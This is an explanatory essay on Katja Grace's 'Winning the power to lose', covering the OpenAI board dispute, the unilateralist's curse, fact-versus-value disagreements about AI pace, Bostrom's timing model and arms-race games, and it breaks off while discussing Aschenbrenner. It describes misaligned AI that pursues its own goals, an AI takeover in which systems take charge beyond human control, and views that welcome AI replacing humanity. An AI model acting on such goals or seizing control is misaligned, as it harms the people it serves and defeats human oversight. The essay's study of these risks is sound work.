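# Katja Grace's "Winning the power to lose" and the case against racing to build AI

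## What the post argues

*Winning the power to lose* is a short essay by Katja Grace, a researcher who studies the future effects of artificial intelligence, about the dispute between people who want to develop AI fast and people who want to go carefully. Grace argues that the side that wins control over the pace can still lose, because both sides face the result, which could kill them. She first published the essay on her Substack newsletter on 11 November 2024, with the subtitle "The doomed dog's victory". On 20 May 2025 she posted it on LessWrong, a forum where many people who worry about AI write. The forum later curated the essay, which means it selected the essay to promote to readers.

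Grace co-founded AI Impacts, a research organisation best known for surveying AI researchers about their expectations. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues collected predictions from 2,778 published researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Most of the researchers put the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly bad outcome at 5% or more, according to *Katja Grace* (2024), a profile for TIME's list of influential people in AI.

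People who fear that AI could cause human extinction reason that developers might build an AI far more capable than people, and that it might be misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its makers did not intend and that conflict with human interests. It would then have reason to push people out of its way, and people would be badly placed to resist. "If it's much smarter than you, it will beat you," the entrepreneur Liron Shapira told Julia Steinberg of The Free Press. Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* explains that research on making AI safe lags behind research on making it powerful, so the cautious want to hold back powerful systems until safety work catches up. Accelerationists (here, anyone who favours going fast on AI, whether or not they belong to the "effective accelerationism" or e/acc movement) mostly think the danger is small or imaginary.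 Guillaume Verdon, a founder of that movement, puts the probability of such a catastrophe at "zero or near zero".

### The fight at OpenAI

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. The board, which belonged to the nonprofit that controlled the company, cited a lack of "consistent candor", according to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity*. Microsoft, a large investor, said it would hire Altman. More than seven hundred employees signed a letter threatening to quit, according to Columbia Journalism Review. Altman was chief executive again by 22 November.

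Much of the press told this as a war between two ideologies, with the cautious on the board and the accelerationists behind Altman. Steinberg's report had the e/accs "in control" at the end of it. Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, came to a similar verdict by Grace's account: those who favoured going fast had now won against those who favoured caution. (The essay opens with the words "Last November", which mean November 2023. The LessWrong date makes this easy to get wrong.)

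The story may not be right. The board complained about Altman's candour, not about speed, and Axios' *AI's destiny* (2024) noted the following March that the directors who ousted him had never explained how he lost their trust. Altman had also argued for government regulation of AI, which Truthdig takes as a sign that he was no full-blown accelerationist. Grace doesn't address these doubts. She asks readers to suppose that Roose was right and that the accelerationists would set the pace from then on, and asks what kind of win that would be.

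### The dog, the wheel and the seatbelt

Her answer starts with a dog that gets away from its owner and runs onto the road. The dog has won the power contest and probably feels good about it. But if it wants to stay alive and disagrees with its owner only about how safe roads are, whether it has really won depends on which of them is right about the road.

Grace then compares the power to decide how fast AI develops to a car's steering wheel. When two people want the same outcome but disagree about what will happen, one may win a fight over the wheel, but they win or lose the larger game together. As she writes, "The real game is played against reality."

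The third image is a memory from when Grace was about twelve. On the drive home from a family holiday, her little brother kept taking off his seatbelt and she kept putting it back on. Each of them probably felt righteous whenever they were ahead. Grace happened to be ahead, with his belt on, when an oncoming van hit the car. Her brother stayed in his seat and grew up healthy. Unlike the dog example, this one shows that the loser of a power struggle can be the one who gains most from losing.

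Both stories favor the cautious side. The cautious character is a dog owner or an older sister, the reckless one is a pet or a small child, and the danger is real. A reader who already worries about AI will find the stories more persuasive than the argument warrants. But the argument doesn't depend on the cautious side being right. Grace also covers the reverse case, in which people stop AI over a risk that was never real, and the concerned and the unconcerned both lose.

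Grace admits in a parenthetical aside that probability complicates the picture. She did not expect a crash that day, only thought one likely enough to justify a seatbelt, and she doesn't think AI will definitely destroy humanity either. This matters because the outcome of a gamble doesn't show who was right about the risk. A faction that runs a 20% risk of ruin will survive four times out of five, and will then very likely feel vindicated.

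Grace says most power contests are unlike the one over AI, because the sides really are trying to get more of what they want at each other's expense. She argues that AI risk is different for most people because everybody gains from a great future and from not being dead. The two sides are therefore on the same team and disagree about strategy, so whichever side is further from the truth is "kicking own goals" every time it gets power. She closes by saying that she doesn't think the accelerationists have in fact won control.

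### The argument in steps

Grace does not number her premises. Laid out in order they come to something like this:

1. Both sides want the same thing, a good future with humanity alive in it.
2. What follows from going fast or slow depends on facts about AI, and not on which side made the choice.
3. The outcome is shared. If it is good it is good for both sides, and if it is ruin it is ruin for both.
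4. The side in control chooses the pace by its own beliefs about the risk.
5. A side with less accurate beliefs is more likely to choose the worse pace.

So a side that takes control with mistaken beliefs will probably do worse, by its own standards, than if its better-informed opponents had won.

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that both sides value a good future that arrives soon at 100, a good future that arrives late at 90, and ruin at 0. If going fast carries a 20% risk of ruin and going carefully a 5% risk, going fast has an expected value of 0.80 × 100 = 80, and going carefully 0.95 × 90 = 85.5. If the risks are instead 2% and 1%, the expected values are 98 and 89.1. In both cases, these values are the same whichever side is in control. An accelerationist who wins control in the first case and goes fast therefore gets 80, but would have got 85.5 by losing to the side that goes carefully.

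Premise 5 needs the words "more likely" because a side can be further from the truth and still choose correctly. With the risk of caution at 5%, speed is the better choice whenever its own risk is below 14.5%. If the true risk of speed is 20%, someone who believes it is 60% is off by 40 points but correctly chooses caution, while someone who believes it is 14% is off by only six points but wrongly chooses speed. Grace's line about own goals is therefore a little too simple, since the right choice depends only on which side of the threshold the risk falls.

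Grace goes further, saying that if one side seizes control and you know nothing about who is correct, the seizure is as likely as not a loss, even for the side that made it. That is true only if you have no more reason to trust one side than the other, and hardly anyone is in that position. The factions certainly aren't, since each thinks it has the better evidence and will see its own seizure of control as a gain.

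The step has a second problem, because even odds of being right don't imply even stakes. Suppose an observer thinks the two worlds above are equally likely, and the accelerationists take over from a cautious party and go fast. Everyone loses 5.5 points in the dangerous world and gains 8.9 in the safe one, for an average gain of 1.7. If speed instead carries a 50% risk in the dangerous world, it is worth only 50 there, the loss grows to 35.5, and the takeover produces an average loss of 13.3. The chance that the accelerationists are right is one half in both cases. Grace does recognize that the two errors differ in size, since she describes an AI that ends humanity as "similarly but worse" compared with one that people scuttle for nothing, but she doesn't account for this difference in the coin-flip sentence.

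### Who tends to grab the wheel

An observer might also have a general reason to distrust whoever takes control, without knowing anything about AI. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe such a reason. Suppose that $N$ people can each launch a project on their own, that the project's true value to everyone is $V$, and that each person launches it if their own estimate of $V$ is above zero. Each estimate is $V$ plus a random error, too high as often as too low. Write $F(x)$ for the chance that an error is below $x$. If $V$ is negative, so that nobody should launch, a single person does so by mistake with probability $p = 1 - F(-V)$. The probability that at least one of the $N$ does is

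$$P = 1 - (1-p)^N = 1 - F(-V)^N$$

With normally distributed errors of standard deviation 1 and a true value of −1, this gives about 16% for one person, 29% for two, 50% for four and 58% for five. Nobody in the model is selfish or has biased judgment. The problem arises because the most optimistic estimate determines what happens to everybody. Economists call the same effect in auctions the winner's curse, because the winning bidder tends to be the one who overrated the goods.

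This fits AI fairly well in one respect. If several companies or states can each build a dangerous system without asking the others, the one that goes ahead is probably the one that most underrates the danger. Someone who knew only that one had gone ahead while the rest held back should therefore think that going ahead was more likely than not a mistake.

The model fits the scene in Grace's essay less well. Her scene has two factions and one wheel, and the effect is weak with only two parties. Control also doesn't go to whoever has the most optimistic estimate. At OpenAI, the threat of a mass resignation strongly influenced who ended up in charge. The model also assumes independent errors, but people who build AI read the same papers and talk to each other constantly, so their mistakes are probably correlated, which makes the curse milder.

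The unilateralist's curse can also affect the cautious. Bostrom and colleagues point out that when any single member of a group can block a project, the same mathematics applies with the sign reversed, and the most pessimistic estimate decides the outcome. Their examples are vetoes in the United Nations Security Council and treaties that every signatory must ratify. If a worried faction gained the power to halt AI alone, an observer would have the same reason to suspect it of too much pessimism. The model therefore gives grounds to distrust the power to act alone, whether to build AI or to halt it.

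Their remedy is for each party to consider what the project is worth given that everyone else has looked at it and declined, and to require a higher estimate before acting. In one version of the model, the required estimate rises from zero to 0.54 for two agents and to 1 for four. They also address the objection that history seems to be full of people who were right to ignore their peers. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War, would have stayed silent if he had deferred to colleagues with the same clearance. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have been so deferential that some excess of unilateral action did them good. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that unilateral action can also make AI safer, because if one state works out how to handle alignment and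 shares the method, other states will probably adopt it.

### An older puzzle, and a complaint

Under the LessWrong version a commenter called Multicore wrote that the essay was reminiscent of *The Epistemic Prisoner's Dilemma*, an older post on the same forum by the user MBlume. In that puzzle an epidemic has struck a village with two doctors. One is more than 99% sure that it is malaria, the other equally sure that it is bird flu. An authority who knows the answer, and whom both trust, puts them in separate rooms. The malaria doctor may take 5,000 units of malaria medicine or 10,000 units of bird-flu medicine. The bird-flu doctor may take 5,000 units of bird-flu medicine or 10,000 of malaria medicine. The village ends up with the following:

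| | Bird-flu doctor takes 5,000 bird flu | Bird-flu doctor takes 10,000 malaria |
|---|---|---|
| **Malaria doctor takes 5,000 malaria** | 5,000 malaria, 5,000 bird flu | 15,000 malaria, 0 bird flu |
| **Malaria doctor takes 10,000 bird flu** | 0 malaria, 15,000 bird flu | 10,000 malaria, 10,000 bird flu |

Going by their own diagnosis, each doctor does better by taking the 5,000 units, whatever the other does. If both do this, the village gets 5,000 useful units, but if both take the medicine they believe worthless, it gets 10,000, whichever diagnosis is right.

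The doctors, like Grace's factions, want the same thing and differ only about the facts. But each doctor has a separate choice to make, so they can strike a bargain that leaves them better off whoever is right. Grace's factions share one steering wheel, and her essay offers them no such bargain. They can do better only if the person steering is less wrong. A sequel, *The True Epistemic Prisoner's Dilemma*, points out that the symmetry between two doctors in a story is easy to see because the reader stands outside their quarrel. It therefore puts the reader in a dispute with a creationist, where the symmetry is much harder to feel. Grace asks for the same outside view when she writes "you know nothing about who is correct", but her readers mostly have a side.

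Another commenter, YonatanK, could not find "the meat" in the essay. YonatanK argued that a faction can win power and then lead its own group to a worse result, that this is one of the most basic facts of politics, and that anyone who has voted in a national election has weighed who would keep the country safe as well as who would get them a larger share. YonatanK also thought Grace was plainly wrong that most power contests are not about shared outcomes, and objected that some accelerationists might have different aims and try to take the whole prize for themselves.

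The first half of this is fair, since the idea is old and Grace's three images are clear but not especially new. But if YonatanK is right that politics is mostly about shared outcomes, then her reasoning applies to more cases than she claimed, and she loses only the contrast with other contests. People also forget familiar ideas. For example, the coverage of Altman's return treated it as a victory for one camp, with little discussion of whether that camp would like the result.

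Ruby, who wrote the curation notice, liked the essay for roughly this reason and compared it with getting your way at work. Ruby's point was that your own ideas always feel better to you, but getting to carry them out is a win only if they actually are better. Ruby added that in simpler times a person in power perhaps did win personally, in money and status, but that humanity is now reaching stakes where everyone wins or loses together. Many of the other commenters did not accept that.

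## Whether the two sides disagree about facts or about values

Most of the objections were to Grace's first premise, that both sides want the same future and differ only about what will happen. One way to test it is to imagine that two people who disagree about how fast to build AI agreed on every relevant probability. If they would still disagree about the pace, they differ about values, and Grace is wrong to call their dispute "infighting on the same team".

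### How far apart the estimates are

The two sides disagree a good deal about facts. Matthew Barnett, who places himself on the accelerationist side, commented under Grace's essay that he puts the chance of AI directly causing human extinction within 30 years at roughly 4%. Logan Riggs, who leans the other way, put his "P(doom)", the forum's shorthand for the probability of an AI catastrophe, at about 10%. A commenter called Random Developer, who wants a permanent halt, reached 40.5% by multiplying a 50% chance of human-level AI within ten years by a 90% chance that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) soon follows and a 90% chance that people then lose control of it.

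The researchers in Grace's 2023 survey mostly gave risk estimates close to Barnett's. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods says that the survey asked about extinction or something similar in four wordings, three of which got a median answer of 5% and one 10%. Only 15% of the people contacted took part, but respondents who had hardly thought about the subject also gave a median of 5%, so the figure can't be due to worried people volunteering. On one wording, which 1,321 people answered, the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). A mean so far above the median implies that a minority gave very high numbers. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024. When a forum user asked for newer figures in Chalk (2025), *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, Grace replied that the results "should be out soon".

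Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI on people's ratings of its answers, is much more worried. In November 2026 he told an audience in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Field 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). He defines a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue their own goals and are in charge, and even Donald Trump could no more stop them than an ordinary person could stop the US military (Wells 2026, *Driverless*). Christiano then said on a podcast that the risk over the next year looked more like 10% than 1%. He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but said he was speaking as a private citizen (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

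Barnett's figure is for extinction and Christiano's is for takeover, which people might survive, but that difference can't explain the whole gap. Barnett's 4%, spread evenly over 30 years, is about 0.14% a year, and Christiano's figure is about 70 times as high. If only one takeover in ten led to extinction, Christiano's figure would still imply an extinction risk about seven times Barnett's. Some of the gap may come from timing, because Barnett wrote in 2025 and Christiano wrote later, citing hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems had since produced in about a month.

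A gap this wide could by itself explain why one person wants to speed up and another wants to stop. More than half of the AI researchers in a recent survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). But we can't tell from that preference alone whether it comes from their beliefs about the facts or from their values.

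### The same odds, different gambles

Adam Kaufman wrote in the top-rated comment under the essay that not all accelerationists think the risk is near zero. He said some people would happily accept a 50% chance of death for a 50% chance of superintelligence that does what people want, while others would refuse a 10% chance of extinction even for a 90% chance of utopia.

Suppose death has a value of 0, utopia a value of 1, and life without superintelligence a value of $u$, somewhere in between. Someone who goes by expected value should gamble whenever the chance of survival is above $u$. Suppose also that Kaufman's bold gambler has a $u$ of 0.5, the cautious one has a $u$ of 0.9, and both know the risk of death is 30%. Gambling then raises expected value from 0.5 to 0.7 for the bold one and lowers it from 0.9 to 0.7 for the cautious one. They agree on every fact and rank the three outcomes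 in the same order, but they disagree about whether to gamble because they value life without superintelligence differently.

So Grace's argument needs both sides to rank the outcomes the same way and to be about equally content with life as it is. With these two people, the argument works if the risk is below 10%, when both would go ahead, or above 50%, when neither would. Between those levels, whoever wins control gains something at the other's expense, at least until the outcome is known.

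Riggs replied that Kaufman's example leaves out what happens to someone who declines the gamble. Nobody can choose a normal life with no risk of death. A terminally ill person might reasonably take the even gamble, but most people aren't terminally ill, and most have younger relatives whose lives would also be at stake. So $u$ depends partly on facts, such as how long people have left to live, which narrows the disagreement about values without removing it.

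Knight Lee, another commenter, thought the disagreement was mostly factual because favouring speed is so closely correlated with believing the risk is low. Lee conceded that some people see the danger and race anyway, out of fear that an adversary will get there first, but counted that as a factual disagreement too, about how bad the adversary's victory would be. The correlation is probably real, but it is weak evidence that the disagreement is factual, because people who want AI soon for other reasons may believe AI is safe partly because that belief suits what they want.

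### What a year of delay costs

Barnett's own, more specific objection was that slowing AI could delay medical advances that would have saved "our aging parents" and billions of other people. Even an accurate forecast of that delay wouldn't settle how bad it would be, because that depends on values.

Riggs quantified this. About 1% of the world's population dies each year. If safe superintelligence would quickly end those deaths, a year's delay would mean that about 1% of people die who could have been saved. If a catastrophe would kill everyone, and only people now alive count, the delay must cut the risk of catastrophe by more than about one percentage point to be worthwhile. That is impossible if the total risk is below 1%.

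The exact threshold is slightly lower, because some of the people who die waiting would have died in the catastrophe anyway. If the risk is $p$, a delay cuts it by $r$, and a share $d$ of people die in the meantime, waiting is better when

$$(1-d)(1-p+r) > 1-p, \quad\text{that is,}\quad r > \frac{d(1-p)}{1-d}$$

The disagreement then depends on how much a delay would improve safety. Barnett was very sceptical that a one-year pause would lower his 4% much. He argued that safety research needs constant feedback from building AI and using it in the world, which a pause would cut off. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, answered with a more carefully designed two-year pause, which would begin when AI systems could do all safety-relevant work themselves. It would halt gains in underlying capability but let companies keep putting existing systems to use, which partly addresses Barnett's point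 about feedback. Greenblatt thought such a pause would cut the risk of a takeover by about a half, or maybe a third.

Putting his estimate into Riggs's rule, and treating a takeover as if it killed everyone, gives the following, in percentage points:

| Risk without a pause | Cut needed for two years to pay | Cut if the pause removes a third | Cut if the pause removes half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% (Barnett) | 1.9 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
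| 5% (survey median) | 1.9 | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| 10% (Riggs) | 1.8 | 3.3 | 5.0 |

At 10%, the pause is clearly worth it, even for someone who cares only about people alive today. At 4%, if Greenblatt's more hopeful figure is right, it roughly breaks even. So two people who weigh ageing parents as Barnett does could still disagree about the pause because they differ on whether it would work. Barnett more or less granted this later in the thread, when he wrote that his disagreement with Greenblatt "primarily stems from differing factual assumptions".

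### People not yet born

Michael Dickens pointed out that Riggs's rule holds only for someone who doesn't care at all about people who aren't yet born. Riggs agreed, and said that if those people count, a drastically smaller cut in risk would justify a delay.

If the future that extinction would destroy is worth $k$ times as much as everyone now alive, the reduction in risk needed to justify a year's delay falls from one point to about $1/(1+k)$ points. That is 0.1 points if $k$ is 9 and 0.01 if $k$ is 99. No forecast can determine $k$. Barnett sets it low, writing that unborn people are "merely potential" and that whether they ever exist is up to us.

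Greenblatt first equated a year of delay with 0.1 percentage points of existential risk. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, called this very aggressive. He doubted that any government facing the choice directly would accept a 0.1% risk of extinction to get advanced AI a year sooner, and guessed that society would endorse something nearer 0.01%. Their disagreement turned out to be mostly about what the number included, rather than about values. Greenblatt's figure allowed for the chance that a nuclear war or some other shock during the delay would leave worse people in charge of AI. Without such shocks, his figure was 0.002 percentage points, which is stricter than Habryka's. Habryka said that the higher figure made sense with those shocks included.

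The difference with Barnett didn't go away. He thought the common-sense figure was closer to 1 point than 0.1, because societies spend enormous sums on health care and very little on preventing extinction. Greenblatt objected that they spend even less on research explicitly aimed at ageing, and that people care more about their children growing up than about old people living longer. Barnett answered that much of ordinary medicine is in effect treatment for ageing, and Greenblatt was partly persuaded.

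These rates differ by a factor of 500, far more than Barnett's and Riggs's estimates of the risk do. But the choice of rate affects whether to pause only if a year's delay would reduce the risk by between 0.002 and 1 percentage point. If the risk is around 10% and a pause works as well as Greenblatt expects, a pause is worthwhile at every one of these rates. If a pause does almost nothing, as Barnett expects, the answer depends on how much weight the unborn get. Barnett is therefore right that values matter, but they matter so much in his case because of his view of the facts.

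### Bostrom's operation

Nick Bostrom makes the fullest case for building superintelligence quickly for the sake of people alive today. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues that developing it is less like playing Russian roulette than like having risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. He adopts a person-affecting view, which here means that he counts only the interests of existing people.

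His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People have on average 40 years left. If superintelligence held everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. A launch that kills everyone with probability $x$ raises life expectancy as long as

$$(1-x)\cdot 1400 > 40$$

which holds for any risk below about 97%. The figure is startling, but it comes almost entirely from the 1,400 years. If superintelligence only raised the 40 years to 60, the same calculation would allow a risk of up to 33%.

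Bostrom also asks how long to delay launch while safety work reduces the risk. Under most of the assumptions he tries, the best delay is a few years at most, unless the risk starts very high and falls slowly. Very slow safety progress favours an early launch because waiting helps little, and very fast progress does too because the risk soon becomes small. Often the best plan is to move quickly until the system is nearly ready, then pause briefly before using it fully. That is close to the pause Greenblatt wants, although the two men have very different sympathies.

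In the model, everyone has the same chance of dying each year, whatever their age, which may bias it toward building AI sooner. If people have 40 years left on average, that chance is 2.5% a year. But by Bostrom's own count 170,000 people die each day, which is only about 0.75% of the world's population a year. If the risk from AI starts at 20% and safety work removes a tenth of what is left every year, the best delay is less than a year when 2.5% of people die each year, and about eight years when 1% do.

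A patient also consents to surgery. David Patterson, a commenter on Grace's essay, imagined injecting a friend's six-year-old daughter with something that has a 10% chance of killing her and a 50% chance of extending her life to 200 years. Her life expectancy would rise, but her mother would rightly be furious. Greenblatt guessed that a common-sense view concerned only with living people would favor delaying AI indefinitely once the share of them expected to die reached somewhere between 5% and 20%, far below 97%, even if waiting did nothing to lower the risk.

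In *full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström calls accelerationism abhorrent in present circumstances and worries that AI will kill him before he turns 65. He is 58, an age at which Bostrom's argument ought to appeal to him.

Bostrom's earlier work is harder to reconcile with Grace's premise. In 2003, he showed that if all possible future generations count, even very long delays can be best if they lower existential risk. Someone could accept every probability in both papers and still reach opposite conclusions about delay, depending on whether they count future generations. When people disagree in that way, one side's victory is a real loss for the other.

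### Humanity's heirs

All of this assumes that AI replacing humanity would be a disaster. The commenter hold_my_fish said that most accelerationists wouldn't accept that description, because they think of AI as a continuation of humanity. The roboticist Hans Moravec called such machines "mind children". Another commenter, lumpenspace, used the word "doom" only for a universe with no intelligence in it, and thought that outcome was more likely if nobody builds advanced AI.

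Part of the disagreement is about what AI successors would be like. The commenter hold_my_fish argued that capable systems facing the same problems converge on similar solutions, so artificial descendants would behave much as biological ones would. Richard Kennaway replied that evolution is an obvious counterexample, since it has produced both crabs and trees. quetzal_rainbow added that most traits that become fixed in a species are neutral accidents, so the future might well go to a creature with an arbitrary goal, such as making paperclips. An accelerationist who expected that might change sides. Knight Lee made the same point, saying that people who welcome a successor tend to assume it will be happy, or at least interesting.

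But some of them would welcome it regardless. Asked whether a paperclip-maker was extremely unlikely, or whether AI would count as humanity's continuation even then, hold_my_fish answered yes to both, on the ground that nobody controls their descendants' values anyway. Barnett has a different reason for a similar conclusion. He holds that satisfying preferences is what matters morally, and that an AI capable of long-term planning would have preferences that count, however bizarre they look to humans. When he thinks about distant generations he doesn't particularly favour humans over AIs. (Greenblatt replied that even on this view some AI futures could be many orders of magnitude better than others, so there would still be a lot to be careful about.)

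This objection defeats the premise for anyone who is firmly content for AI to succeed humanity. Kaufman's gamblers and Bostrom's patients agree that extinction is the worst result, but someone with this view does not. If such a person took control and AI replaced humanity, they would get what they wanted and their opponents would not. Grace's claim covers only "most of us", and people with this view are probably a small minority, though no survey in the debate counts them.

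### Who keeps the gains

If some accelerationists kept the whole prize for themselves, as YonatanK feared, even a good outcome wouldn't be good for both sides.

In the earlier made-up case, going carefully was worth 85.5 and going fast carried a 20% risk of ruin. If the side in control could take 150 for itself and leave the other 50, instead of each getting 100, going fast would be worth 0.8 × 150 = 120 to the side in control and 0.8 × 50 = 40 to the other. A faction could therefore know the risk exactly and still choose to run it without making a mistake by its own standards.

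A faction that seeks the larger share of the gains still gets nothing if the outcome is ruin, so once the risk passes 43%, even that faction does better by going carefully. If AI systems take over in Christiano's sense, no one keeps the larger share, including whoever built them. The possibility of unequal gains therefore limits Grace's argument to cases where the danger is high or where the winners can't keep much more than the losers.

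A commenter called george_adams observed that people, typically men, will risk death for status, and that the builders of advanced AI will gain status right up to the point of ruin. Someone who wants those years of status badly enough has knowingly accepted the danger, whereas the dog in Grace's essay is confused about the road.

Grace is probably right that most people want a good future and don't want to die, but her argument has to hold for the few who control AI development. People who choose to build AI could easily be more willing than others to gamble, more drawn to the idea of AI succeeding humanity, or more hopeful of keeping the gains for themselves.

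## Whether AI development is an arms race

As Knight Lee conceded, some people see the danger in AI and race anyway because they fear that someone worse will get there first. This reasoning is harder to answer than plain optimism because it can persuade even someone who shares all of Grace's fears. Grace answers it mostly outside *Winning the power to lose*, in pieces she wrote between 2022 and 2026. She claims that people can be racing without being in an arms race.

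Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, explains the difference between racing and being in an arms race with a group of champions aggressively playing chess at an event where all the prizes go to whoever wins at checkers. They are playing chess, but the event isn't a chess tournament in the sense that matters, and any of them who wants a prize has a bad strategy. Similarly, people are racing if they go fast in order to be first, but they are in an arms race only if each party does better by going fast whatever the others do. The fact that AI companies are going fast to be first therefore shows that they are racing, but not whether racing is in their interest.

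According to Grace, people use the word "race" to justify moving fast despite great harm to others, and to justify giving up on coordination because rivals are supposedly immovably committed to winning. Both justifications depend on the incentives actually being those of a race. If rivals are only mistaken about their own interests, one could try to persuade them of this.

### Three games

Grace first set this out in numbers in a long essay of December 2022. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, starts from an ordinary arms race between two players. Building weapons costs one unit, and a player who ends up with more weapons takes everything the other has, which is ten units. She then changes the rules so that if anybody builds, both players lose everything. In her last version this destruction happens only half the time, and otherwise the ordinary rules apply. The payoffs,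 with player 1's first, are:

| | Both build | Only player 1 builds | Neither builds |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Arms race** | −1, −1 | 9, −10 | 0, 0 |
| **Suicide race** | −11, −11 | −11, −10 | 0, 0 |
| **Safety-or-suicide race** | −6, −6 | −1, −10 | 0, 0 |

In the arms race, building is better whatever the other player does, though both would prefer that neither built. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. In the suicide race, building is always worse. In the mixed game, the best choice is to copy the other player. If they build, building yields −6 and not building yields −10. If they don't, not building yields 0 and building yields −1.

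The boundaries between the games follow from the same rules. If $p$ is the chance of destruction once anyone builds AI, building alone is worth $9 - 20p$, which is better than doing nothing when $p$ is below 45%. If the other player is building, joining in is worth $-1 - 10p$ and standing aside is worth $-10$, so joining in is better when $p$ is below 90%. On these numbers, AI development would stop being an arms race only if AI were extremely dangerous.

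But the numbers are invented, as Grace stresses, and they treat conquest as exactly as bad as extinction. If extinction counts as a loss of 100 instead of 10, building alone stops being worthwhile at a risk of about 8%, but the 90% figure doesn't change. A second builder adds no danger in her game, so once the other side has started, joining in adds only a loss of one unit. The game therefore gives almost no reason to stay out of a race that has already begun, though it gives a strong reason not to start one.

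The same essay has a more detailed model, in which each player divides effort between safety and speed, and some of one player's safety work helps the other. In Grace's example, your best move is to put everything into safety, even though the numbers seem to make a clear case for racing. She assumes that unaligned AI has a 7% chance of causing doom and a further 7% chance of locking in something mediocre. The opponent puts everything into speed and is somewhat more likely than you to squander a good outcome. Full investment in safety cuts your chance of winning from 50% to zero, but half of it carries over to the opponent's AI.

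A rough calculation shows why. If a utopia counts as 1, anything else counts as 0, and the opponent spoils 5% of good outcomes, the expected value when both sides race is about 0.84. If you work only on safety, the opponent certainly wins, but the 14% risk falls to 7%, and the expected value is about 0.88. Safety work has the higher expected value only if the carry-over is above roughly 16%. Grace's friends objected that the other side might not use your safety research, and they are right to want to race if the other side would ignore nearly all of it.

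### Thin ice

Grace made the argument to a wider audience in May 2023, in a TIME article called "AI Is Not an Arms Race". She wrote that in a classic arms race somebody could always get ahead and win, but with AI "the winner may be advanced AI itself". She listed other factors that affect the incentives: how much going slower improves safety, how far one party's safety work protects everyone, whether coming second means a small loss or a disaster, how much the danger rises when more parties speed up, and how others respond.

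Grace's analogy was a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by stepping carefully. But one person reasons that a sprint might break the ice, that Bob might sprint anyway, and that they can surely sprint more carefully than Bob. A second sprinter makes things worse here, unlike in the 2022 table.

A worked example shows how much that changes. Suppose that a safe win is worth 100 to you, a rival's safe win is worth $L$ to you, and ruin is worth 0. If you hold back, the rival wins, with a 20% risk of ruin. If you race, the risk is 40% and each of you wins half the time. Holding back is then worth $0.8L$, and racing is worth

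$$0.6 \times (0.5 \times 100 + 0.5 \times L) = 30 + 0.3L$$

So racing pays only if $L$ is below 60. The threshold depends heavily on how much racing adds to the 20% risk:

| Risk of ruin if both race | Racing pays if a rival's safe win is worth less than |
|---|---|
| 20% | 100 |
| 30% | 78 |
| 40% | 60 |
| 60% | 33 |
| 80% | 14 |

Most of the dispute about racing concerns these two quantities: how bad a rival's win would be and how much racing adds to the danger. The example also covers a reckless rival. If the rival alone would run a 50% risk and your joining lowered it to 40%, you should race even if you didn't mind who won. The careful sprinter believes this about Bob and could be right, but every runner has a motive to believe it about their rivals.

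$L$ also differs from person to person. Grace pointed out in TIME that for most people it may not matter much whether Meta beats Microsoft, though it matters a great deal to researchers and investors seeking fame and fortune. Suppose a competitor's win is worth 20 to a founder and 100 to a member of the public. At a 40% risk, racing raises the founder's expected value from 16 to 36 and lowers the other person's from 80 to 60. The founder may be right that the race is real, but it doesn't follow that anyone else should want it to happen.

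### The wooden horse

By 2026 Grace thought the distinction was too easy to forget, so she illustrated it with a "Trojan horse race." In it, several cities are each trying to drag a wooden horse through their own gates before their enemies do the same. Nobody knows whether a given horse holds treasure or enemy soldiers. Grace asks whether you would want the biggest horse in your own town square just because you heard that other cities were pulling theirs in.

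A LessWrong commenter on *AI as a Trojan horse race* objected that a city in the analogy can survive by staying out of the race, whereas a rival's misaligned AI would ruin everyone. Another suggested changing the analogy so that the competitors live inside the same walls and pull their horses into different districts. The correction is fair, and it means that abstaining doesn't keep you safe, since your neighbour's horse can kill you too. But it also means that each extra horse endangers the whole city.

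One critic laid out four outcomes, according to whether you win or lose and whether the AI is aligned. If it is unaligned, you are at its mercy whoever built it. If it is aligned, winning is far better than losing. The critic concluded that a player can rationally either play as hard as possible or find a way to stop the whole game. Winning is never worse than losing in these comparisons, but the argument assumes that playing hard doesn't affect the chance of alignment. In the worked example, winning is also never worse than losing, yet holding back is still the better choice when $L$ is above 60. The critic's last remark, that none of the four outcomes is good for people who aren't players, is more helpful to Grace, since nearly the whole human race is in that group.

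### The case for winning

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for racing in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*. He argues that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that "those who have it will wield complete dominance over those who don't". He cites the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years more advanced destroyed the Iraqi army in a 100-hour ground war and lost 292 people. He expects superintelligence to produce a century of military progress in less than a decade. At that speed, a two-year lead would equal at least twenty years of ordinary progress, which he thinks could be enough to disable an enemy's nuclear weapons.

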